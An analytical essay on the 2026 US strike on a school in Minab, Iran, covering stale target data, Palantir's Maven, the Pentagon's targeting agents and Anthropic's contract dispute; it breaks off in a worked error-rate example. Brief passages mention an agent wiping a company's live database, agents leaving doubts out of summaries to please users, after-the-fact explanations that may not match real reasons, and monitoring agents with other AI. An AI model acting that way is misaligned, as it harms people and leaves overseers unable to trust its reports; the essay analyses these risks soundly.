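Builders separated the school from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. They put up a fence, took down watchtowers and opened three public entrances. The school got a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Commercial satellite images examined by Bloomberg suggest that the dividing walls were complete by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

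The Defense Intelligence Agency's entry for the building still described a military site. The entry was in MIDB, a database from the 1980s that relies heavily on people entering updates by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

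One analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the people who later built the strike plan never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but none updated the entry.

It is unclear how explicit the note was. Press accounts mostly say that the analyst noticed "changes", while Senator Kaine's office (2026), in a July letter to the secretary of defense, assumes that American intelligence had warned that the school should come off the list. A remark about a new wall would have been easier to overlook than one about a playground.

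The *New York Times* reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the playground markings had appeared, and may already have shown that the building was a school. Whoever used the images may have needed them only to measure the building's position, or may have trusted the label and not checked them for signs that it was wrong.

### From the list to the missile

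Officials have described the target in different ways. One person told the *Washington Post* that the building had been identified as a factory and approved for attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the missile had gone astray or planners had mistaken the school for the depot. The preliminary military inquiry pointed to the outdated label from the naval base. These accounts may describe different documents, but if the strike file did list the school as a factory, someone had made a second error in addition to the outdated label.

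Because this was a deliberate target, staff had several chances to catch the error. Doctrine requires them to confirm a target's current status while they develop it. They can also ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. This step is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. US Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not known whether it asked for vetting.

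Military lawyers also review the target list, but a lawyer whose file describes the site as part of a naval base has no obvious reason to object. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they would normally have asked for a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of satellite images (Albergotti 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Several of these checks probably started from the same agency record, so one wrong entry could cause all of those to fail.

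In the most serious allegation, three sources told CNN that staff ignored repeated alerts, in the platform used to develop targets, to re-verify old intelligence, and that they did so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources thought that this had contributed directly to the strike.

Even so, an alert about an old file would not have shown that the building was a school. If the database was as neglected as the former target analyst in the Sky documentary alleged, a large share of files would have carried the same alert. If 600 of 1,000 files carried a warning, a reviewer would have little reason to pick out any one of them and would need a great deal of time to act on them all.

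The site then went into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said work on the target list took minutes, when it had once taken hours. No member of the military's civilian-harm teams looked at the site before the missiles launched.

Officers at Central Command created the coordinates using data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. After that, greater accuracy could only have made the result worse. The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy launches from ships, so no pilot could look at the building and break off the attack. An estimate of civilian harm would not have helped much, since it would have been based on the same identification of the target.

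When news of the war came, the school announced that it was closing and began calling parents, but many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. Airwars (2026), which compiled dozens of accounts, quotes Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers at about 11:16 when a missile hit the school steps. She said a second followed in less than a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal had moved some pupils to the prayer room for protection, and that the second missile hit there.

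Just Security puts the strike earlier, between about 10:00 and 10:45, and counts three missiles, as Iran's education ministry did. It asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first impact. If Zakeri's timing is right, nobody had time to do so. If the gap between impacts was long enough for the principal to shelter the children and phone their parents, the question remains open, and the launch records should show whether anyone did.

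### The death toll

Published death tolls range from 156 to about 180. The first reports put the toll at 40, and the next day Iran's education ministry announced that 149 students had died. In March, a US official said at least 165 civilians had died, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* that the toll was at least 175. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* repeats that figure, as does an April letter from a group of senators, published by Senator Luján's office (2026). The senators called the strike "likely the deadliest child casualty event by American forces since 1991".

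The New Arab, citing Iranian state media, reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, a total of 182. Other outlets gave 168 as the total number of dead, so this count may include the teachers twice. It may also be the source of the "about 180" in some American reports.

On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County reduced the official death toll from 168 to 156. The prosecutor counted 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. Doctors could not identify about 40 percent of the bodies at first, and many identifications needed DNA tests. Of the dead students, 73 were boys and 47 were girls, though most American reports describe a girls' school.

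Airwars identified the victims by name from independent sources. By October 2026 it had counted at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and at least 95 wounded. Its count and the prosecutor's are the most reliable because both list individuals. The prosecutor's figure is also more credible because an Iranian official had no political reason to lower it.

### An investigation without a report

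Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 11 March, a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, according to The New York Times (2026). President Trump told reporters that month that he believed Iran had hit the school. Iran does not have Tomahawks, and a verified video showed one hitting the naval base beside the school on the day of the strike.

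The Pentagon gave the full investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

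A US official defended the delay to CNN, saying the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers. KEYT, which carried that report, adds that the Pentagon also put off a separate Defense Intelligence Agency review because the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The official's account is plausible for a case that began with a fence built a decade earlier, but it does not explain why the Pentagon withheld conclusions it had already reached, such as whose missile it was.

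Most of what is known about the full review comes from a Bloomberg investigation published on 18 September. Officials involved in the review described a series of preventable failures, including bad intelligence, outdated images and too much trust in Maven. They said that some people at Central Command had expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. The pace of the opening attack had also left less time for further confirmation.

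This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If staff relied on Maven to warn them about old data, they presumably took the absence of a warning to mean there was no problem, but CNN's sources said that staff saw warnings and dismissed them. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the system where analysts built the files but were not carried over into Maven. That would repeat what happened to the 2019 note. Different people may also have made different mistakes, or some sources may be shifting the blame, since staff who ignored an alert would have an interest in saying that the software should have caught the problem.

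### The people who had been hired to prevent this

The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and hired about 166 people across the department to carry it out. The plan included using AI to reduce risk. Its rationale was partly military, because a strike on a misidentified building also misses the intended target. A study of more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan.

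The staff included people with firsthand experience of targeting. ProPublica describes a senior adviser named Bryant whose supervisor at the new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had worked on strike teams and as a United Nations war crimes investigator. Bryant lost his job in 2025 after Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, made "lethality" the priority.

By the time of the strike, the civilian-harm teams had shrunk by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, according to Bloomberg. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre fell from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures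 to reduce civilian harm (The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*, 2026).

Democratic senators and humanitarian groups have asked whether the cuts contributed to the strike, according to Defense One (2026). A rough calculation illustrates the effect of the cuts at Central Command. If checking one target for signs of civilian use takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which is a little more than a week of work for ten people and about three months for one. Such a check should quickly identify a school that has a website.

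But the wrong entry also went uncorrected in the years when these teams were at their largest. They could have caught it only if planners had shown them the Iran list, and there is no public evidence that anyone did in 2023 or 2024. The cuts probably removed the last realistic chance to catch the error before the war, but they cannot explain why it had not been corrected earlier.

### Palantir's denial and its new feature

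A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the information that goes into Maven.

This account of who owns the data is reasonable, but it leaves out the product's design. Maven merges records from many sources and recommends targets, so a user could easily assume that it would also detect an out-of-date source. A company that knows its users make this assumption can correct it in training.

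After the strike, Palantir added a function of this kind. According to a person familiar with the work, it rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify the target, and points out inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Bloomberg's sources said that it had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that Palantir could have built the feature earlier if a customer had asked for it or the company had thought of it, though adding a safeguard is not an admission of fault.

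Whether it would have saved the school depends on what it can search. In the official target database, it would have found only an entry that had listed the site as "military" for years. To catch the error, it would have needed the analyst's note, a recent image or a public map. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review, and this seems an easy check for fixed sites.

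The feature could also encourage the same misplaced trust. Suppose 20 of 1,000 files describe places that have since become civilian, and the software flags 15. The other five reach the staff without a warning, and reviewers who have just seen the software catch 15 mistakes may be less inclined to look for more. The Pentagon could test for this by planting files it knows are wrong and counting how many get past both the software and the staff.

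In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that the company was focusing on civilian protection as it prepared for a divided Washington. Shabibi published the Somalia analysis the same day, and it did not support that pitch. Palantir would have a stronger case if it or the Pentagon published how many wrong targets the new function has stopped.

### Did the software matter?

Albergotti's sources blamed the people who collect intelligence and compile target lists. They argued that the building had been mislabeled long before the war, and that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list. They thought better software might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images or finding the school with an internet search. A similar mistake occurred without such software in 1999, when American forces bombed the Chinese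 embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

These are good arguments about where the error came from, but they date from March, before the reports about the 2019 note, the ignored alerts and the staff who expected Maven to find stale records. Officials also told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. That may still be true of the original mistake, but the later reporting is about why nobody corrected it.

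Crootof also blames the Pentagon for designing a poor decision-making process, but she argues that AI lets such a process repeat bad data and human mistakes faster and on a larger scale. She cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had marked the plane with a fighter's icon, and the crew followed the label despite data that contradicted it.

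Just Security suggests a similar mechanism at Minab. If Maven took in the old classification without checking it, the software did not create the error but "may have laundered it into the strike package" with a false appearance of analytical confidence. The recommendation may have been sound for an IRGC naval building, but this was no longer one.

These explanations differ on whether a slower staff would have caught the mistake. People had reviewed the building several times without the pressure of a war and left the label unchanged, which gives some reason to doubt it. But those reviews did not come just before an attack, when reviewers have the most reason to look closely at an image. Spending hours on the target list would also have given more people a chance to search for the site's name online, though we don't know whether anyone would have done so.

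The evidence that trust in Maven contributed to the strike is still thin. It comes from anonymous officials describing a report that nobody outside the government has read, and they did not say whether the people who expected a warning had handled the Minab file. If they had, the software's design and the training of its users contributed to the children's deaths. If they worked on other targets, misplaced trust was a weakness at Central Command but perhaps not a cause of this strike. Maven's records could probably settle the question.

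Jack Shanahan, the general who once led Project Maven, gave the *Los Angeles Times* an explanation that depends less on the software. He said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. A military short of people who can check a target will be especially attracted to software that shortens the work, and will have fewer people able to notice when it is wrong.

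### Mistake or recklessness

Human Rights Watch and Just Security both concluded in March that the strike broke the law of war because the attackers had not done everything feasible to verify the target. That conclusion did not depend on who or what had made the mistake. Just Security thought a war crimes case under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, would probably fail. The treaty makes it a crime to attack civilian objects intentionally, and nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Just Security saw a better chance under American military law, which can punish a service member, but not a civilian analyst, for neglecting a known duty.

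In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to verify "went beyond mere negligence" because the attackers had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly.

The two conclusions differ partly because they concern different crimes, but also because they depend on what the commanders knew. Just Security had allowed that its answer could be different if commanders had received a specific warning. The alerts CNN described fall between no warning and a specific one, since they were about old intelligence in general and not about this building.

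Even a general warning can be enough to show a risk. If one in 200 outdated files describes a place that is now civilian, an officer who approves 1,000 strikes from such files should expect about five to hit civilian sites, even without knowing which. The charge of recklessness depends on whether the approving officers knew how many files were out of date, which the unreleased report may settle. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians", but the UN mission did not accuse it of hitting civilians intentionally.

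## Language-model agents and the Pentagon's Agent Network

The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the people who planned the strike. Someone would have had to find the note and compare it with the target file to catch the contradiction. The Pentagon wants software to do this sort of work. On 25 June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a project to build AI agents for targeting and battle management. An agent is software built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and uses other tools to carry them out.

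### How an agent differs from ranking software

Most earlier targeting software follows steps that its developers set in advance. An advanced example is Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control platform, which connects thousands of sensors and weapons, translates their data into a common format and shows operators a single picture. It also prioritises data when bandwidth is short, can recommend sending a drone where information is poor, and passes orders to crewed and uncrewed systems. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) found no public evidence that Lattice has a language model at its centre. She expects armed forces to use language-model agents for this work, because older software needs data in expected formats and goals programmed in advance. An operator can set an alert for any vehicle that crosses a line on the map, but cannot tell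 the software halfway through a mission to start looking for a hostage in one of the trucks.

An agent can accept that instruction in plain language. Its language model breaks the goal into steps, picks a tool for the first step, and uses the result to choose the next step. It repeats this until the goal seems to be met. The tools can include databases, image-recognition software, a program that matches weapons to targets, and a system for requesting that a sensor be moved.

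Suppose an officer looking for the rocket truck in the river valley types a request to find the launcher that fired that morning and propose ways to strike it. An agent might proceed like this:

1. It searches the patrol reports and finds one that mentions a long truck beside a barn at dusk. Nobody has tagged the report with coordinates, so the agent works out the location from the text.
2. It checks the sensors. A radar shows a vehicle moving at 72 kilometres an hour, and a camera tracker shows one at 61. The agent treats them as the same vehicle, because the two sensors have different delays and viewing angles. Older software would need a rule written for that pair of sensors.
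3. The newest image is four hours old, so it asks a drone to make another pass.
4. It runs a weapon-pairing program on the result.
5. It writes a summary with three options for the officer.

A ranking program would have done only the fourth step, on data that people had prepared. The officer sees a short list either way, but the ranking program's order depends on weights that someone set beforehand, while the agent's also depends on what it did during the search, such as which reports it opened, whether it matched the right radar track to the truck, and whether it judged one drone pass to be enough. Language models are also partly random, so the same request could lead to a different search the next time.

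Many agents keep a memory of earlier work, which adds another source of variation. Davidovic describes an agent that rates an area as low-threat, then raises the rating six hours later when new radar data resemble the pattern that preceded an earlier ambush. This could save lives, but it also means that two situations that look identical to an officer can produce different advice. The officer may be unable to tell whether the agent drew on additional information or made a mistake.

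### From a demonstration to a Pentagon project

Palantir demonstrated an early version of the idea in 2023. An analyst asked an AI assistant about conditions on a fictional battlefield, received proposed courses of action and used the same screen to advance parts of the plan. According to CSIS, the scenario illustrated planned features, not working ones.

Several such features later became part of the Maven Smart System. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on a unit's own data and tools. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload, and Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build functions that use a language model. In March 2026 Palantir described feeding detections from drone sensors into one of its agents, which recommended next steps. Unlike the 2023 demonstration, which began with an analyst's question, this process began with the sensor detections.

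By then the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 had called for developing agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". *When the Court Said Orwellian* quotes the strategy's line that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its makers and users intend. The trade-off may be sensible for software that drafts supply orders, but in targeting, an imperfectly aligned agent could leave doubts out of a summary because users have rewarded confident answers.

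Days later the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, offered a $100 million prize for "orchestrators", software that directs groups of autonomous vehicles. It wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Davidovic thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to do this, and maybe the only one. Orchestrators would turn commanders' orders into instructions for machines, while Agent Network gives commanders information. If a force combined the two, a language model would interpret both the evidence and the commander's order.

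The Pentagon's digital and AI office runs Agent Network with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Its main contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller company that makes software for coordinating agents. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's statement *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department promises rigorous testing and says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves commanders in charge of every decision.

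That assurance is less clear about selecting targets than about striking them. Suppose the agents examine 1,000 vehicles and offer a commander six. The commander formally selects the target, but the agents have ruled out the other 994 and decided what the commander reads about the six. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would probably not apply to this kind of advice.

Perez reported for MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Predictive targeting could mean estimating where a launcher will be in half an hour, as the computer at Nakhon Phanom did for convoys in 1969. It could also mean estimating which people or places will become threats, which would raise the same problems as Lavender. Perez also reported that units will share agents through a common network instead of each building its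 own, so an improvement or a fault could reach every unit at once.

Since the launch, more information has become public about the conditions around Agent Network than about its performance. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quoted a defence intelligence security official, not directly involved in the project, who described many offices starting to use agents. The official said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and Defense One reported that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Harper reported that in September James Mazol, the senior research official, named secure computing power as one of the Pentagon's biggest constraints, because the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The shortage could slow agents in particular, since an agent may call its language model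 dozens of times to answer one request.

Access is also uneven. In July a Pentagon task force taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that an official who used GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, complained in September of being unable to build any there. That portal is separate from Maven, so the complaint does not show that Agent Network is behind schedule. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any test results for the network or the number of targets it has helped to propose.

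### The work that staff could hand over

Finding available sensors is the most obvious first task for agents. When the rocket truck disappears into a wood, an operator has to find out which other drone is near, who controls it and whether that unit can spare it. An agent could check all of this and send the request in seconds, while there is still a chance of seeing the truck come out. But every drone it borrows leaves some other task. If ten staffs each have an agent requesting the same aircraft, somebody has to set priorities beforehand, because an agent's estimate of how urgent its own request is would be a poor guide.

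Reconciling reports would save more labour. The saving could be large, since Drew Cukor estimated that his analysts once had little time for analysis. Maven already puts many sources on one map, but someone still has to read the text. In one of Davidovic's examples, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request is for a different number of trucks. Older software would probably average the conflicting inputs or drop some. An agent could point out the mismatch, which may mean that some of the trucks are hidden.

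An agent could also prepare target files by gathering the latest images, looking for nearby entries on the no-strike list, recording when a person last reviewed the site and searching public maps for signs of civilian use. If this took two minutes a file, the agent could check 1,000 files in about 33 hours, compared with about three months for Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist. It could also draft 1,000 new nominations in the same time. The time saved protects civilians only if commanders use some of it for checking, which the technology does not require them to do.

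Damage assessment is the riskiest of the four to hand over to an agent without changing the procedure. An agent could combine drone video, pilots' reports and intercepted calls into a draft within minutes of a strike. But a burning truck looks much the same whether it carried rockets or vegetables. An agent that reads the original target file first will tend to describe the wreck as a destroyed launcher, and may then store the strike in its memory as a success to learn from. As a precaution, a second agent or a person could describe the wreck without seeing the file.

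People disagree about how far staff can rely on agents for such work. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, and so cannot avoid errors on tasks that need more. This objection is weaker for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can pass heavy calculation to ordinary software, and comparing a target file with a map is not a hard computation. Companies' experience with agents is more relevant. Illia Pashkov, the founder of an AI company, told Defense One in June 2026 that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, and also cited an agent that wiped a company's live database. He thought the danger was confident agents working without a record of their actions or a person responsible for them. Pashkov has a commercial interest in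 agents, but his two observations are consistent, since an agent that works that fast can also do a lot of damage before anyone looks.

### Davidovic's case against agents in targeting

Davidovic accepts that some military agents are compatible with human control, but she objects to language-model agents that merge intelligence and manage battles where people may be killed. She argues that these agents are useful because they take over initiative and interpretation, which also leaves the people around them with little real judgment to exercise.

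Initiative means choosing what to investigate next and when to involve a person. In older systems, developers fix the points at which the software must stop and ask a person. An agent can instead send another sensor and continue. Even if developers require the agent to consult an officer whenever an identification is doubtful, the language model still determines whether a particular identification is doubtful. It might do so using a record that tree shade changed the colour of a similar vehicle last time.

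Language-model agents interpret orders as well as evidence. A commander might tell an agent to maintain air superiority over a sector. The agent breaks this into smaller goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions. When a new aircraft appears on radar, the agent reorders those goals based on its own interpretation of what the commander wanted.

International proposals generally require some form of human judgment in the use of force, though governments and scholars disagree about its purpose and extent. Davidovic proposes a minimum that most of them could accept, which is that a person's judgment must form part of an ordinary explanation of why the outcome occurred. The intelligence and how somebody interpreted it usually explain most of why a force struck one building and not another. She concludes that if an agent interpreted the intelligence, the officer's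 approval explains very little.

The middle step is the strongest part of this reasoning, and Minab supports it. The outdated label explains much more about why a missile hit the school than the approvals on the first day of the war do. The proposed minimum is easier to dispute. Someone who values human judgment mainly because it prevents errors could accept an agent that explains most of the outcome if it made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced.

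Davidovic answers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. She agrees that nobody has to decide at every step, but thinks the distance between those human judgments and the agent's actions can become too great. After an agent has rewritten its goals and drawn on its memory, the developer's and commander's intentions may no longer explain what it did.

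Others propose that people supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this more seriously, but says that an agent performs too many steps for a person to follow, so only another AI system could keep up. The human supervisor would then judge whether the monitoring software works properly rather than whether the truck is a launcher. She leaves open whether this could be enough.

The third objection, which the Pentagon relies on, is that a commander still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but withheld a video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the officer's omission explains why the man was charged.

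### What defenders can say in reply

Defenders of agents can answer that commanders have always decided on evidence that others selected. The two officers at Nakhon Phanom acted on a few sensor readings, and a three-star commander who approves a list of targets today reads summaries by analysts he has never met. If having others select the evidence is enough to make the final judgment empty, that judgment was already empty when people did the selecting. An agent may even leave out less, because it can read every report, while analysts who spent 97 percent of their time collecting data must have left a great deal unread.

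Legal systems also address the police officer's behaviour by requiring disclosure of evidence that favours the accused. An armed force could similarly require an agent to present each option with the evidence against it, the age of the images and a record of the searches. Ordinary program code, which a language model cannot reinterpret, could block any option that lacked this information. A commander who weighed that evidence and approved the strike would be part of the explanation in Davidovic's sense.

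This reply seems right about planned strikes, where staff have days to read the file. It is much weaker when the system's selling point is that it produces options within seconds. Suppose an agent reads 300 reports, puts 12 in the file and discards 288, one of which records that a family has moved into the building. An officer who reads 20 of the discarded reports at random has about a 7 percent chance of finding it. To do better, the officer needs either a day to read more of them or a second agent that looks for contrary evidence, which the officer then has to trust.

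A human analyst can also be questioned and may remember why a report seemed unimportant, and a commander can discipline an analyst who hid one. An agent can give a reason when asked, but it generates that reason afterward, and the reason may not match what led it to drop the report. The stored record of the agent's searches is better evidence, though it shows what the agent did more reliably than why.

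Davidovic's recommendations are close to what a careful defender of military agents would accept. She considers a ban unrealistic because armed forces are already adopting agents. She wants new testing methods that include the people who work with the agents, safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and limits on how far human judgment can be from the outcome. She also warns governments not to rely mainly on a human signature where it has little effect, because doing so distracts them from measures that would work.

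Annett and Giordano (2026), writing from the military's own university, reach a similar diagnosis in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. They argue that AI increasingly determines which options commanders see, and recommend that doctrine specify where AI informs decisions and keep responsibility with command. This would settle who is responsible for a bad strike and give commanders a reason to demand better files, but it would not give them more time to read those files.

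### The dispute over Anthropic's contract

The first language model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. It was also the first leading model to run on the government's classified networks, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, which began in 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

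In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered his department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and on 26 February the company refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The war with Iran began on 28 February, while Maven was still running on Claude. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and on 6 March the department ordered its products removed within 180 days.

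Anthropic's refusal concerned weapons that attack without human intervention. The Pentagon says Agent Network is not such a weapon, so Anthropic's terms, as the court described them, would probably have allowed Claude to run it. That limit does not cover the earlier stage that worries Davidovic, in which an agent assembles the options and an officer approves one. The dispute was mainly about whether the department or the supplier decides on future uses.

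The Pentagon's best argument is about dependence. Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memorandum supplied most of the official reasons, noted that Anthropic could change the model's safeguards. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, and wrote that they raised concern that the company might disable its software. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote switch. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with the administration, argued that a supplier of essential software creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

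Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco set aside one of the designations. "The record is slim," she wrote of the government's justification in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She also found that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

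The federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that can review the other designation, upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old one forever. They found that the department had acted because of the refused contract term, not the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage and did not apply to a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

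At the hearing in May, one of the two judges who later formed the majority called the model unpredictable and the other called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions would fit any supplier's language model, so they are also reasons for caution about Agent Network.

OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have replaced Claude in Maven. Michael said on 10 September that the department had moved all its Maven work off Claude "months ago" and about 90 percent of its classified work overall. He said Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had argued for the change, and he gave no figures on accuracy. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s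 enterprise genAI portal*).

Michael thinks it was a mistake to rely on a single model, and now wants several because the leading one changes so often. Having several also protects the military if it loses a supplier. But switching models can change how an agent behaves, because the language model interprets the information the agent receives. Two models given the same 300 reports may open different ones, merge different radar tracks and call an officer at different points. Tests of an agent running on Claude are therefore weak evidence of how the same agent would behave on Grok, and staff would have to repeat them after every change of model.

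On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials, including the national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a supporting brief. They wrote that the Pentagon had not reconciled its demand for lethal autonomous weapons with its commitment to follow international law in its military use of AI, according to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, noting that in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

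## How errors build up along the chain

An agent that opens reports, matches radar tracks and ranks weapons makes dozens of choices in a row, and most depend on earlier ones, so an early error can affect later choices. A chain of older programs has the same weakness. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* (Airwars and AI Now Institute, 2026) illustrates this weakness with an interactive story about a fictional six-stage strike, and explains how each kind of software can fail.

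In the story, an army is watching a town in a neighbouring country. A program that looks for changes in satellite images has flagged twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army tracks every phone that enters the centre. One phone sends a text message, and the words "launching soon" in the automatic translation trigger an emergency procedure. The analyst cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring program has rated him seven out of ten, and the army classifies anyone rated seven or higher as an enemy fighter. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and skips part of it. Commanders send a drone, and its software labels four people loading boxes as men of military age. The staff urgently recommend a strike.

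In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf described such systems as algorithms "chained together, each with their own pitfalls". Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. How much error builds up depends on how rare genuine targets are, whether later stages can reject earlier results, and whether the checks share the same mistakes. The worked examples here use invented numbers.

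### Rare targets

Suppose a program examines 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are genuine targets, a base rate of 2 percent. The program identifies 90 percent of the genuine targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, so it nominates 18,000 people correctly and 49,000 wrongly. Its positive predictive value, the share of nominations that are correct, is 18,000 out of 67,000, or about 27 percent.

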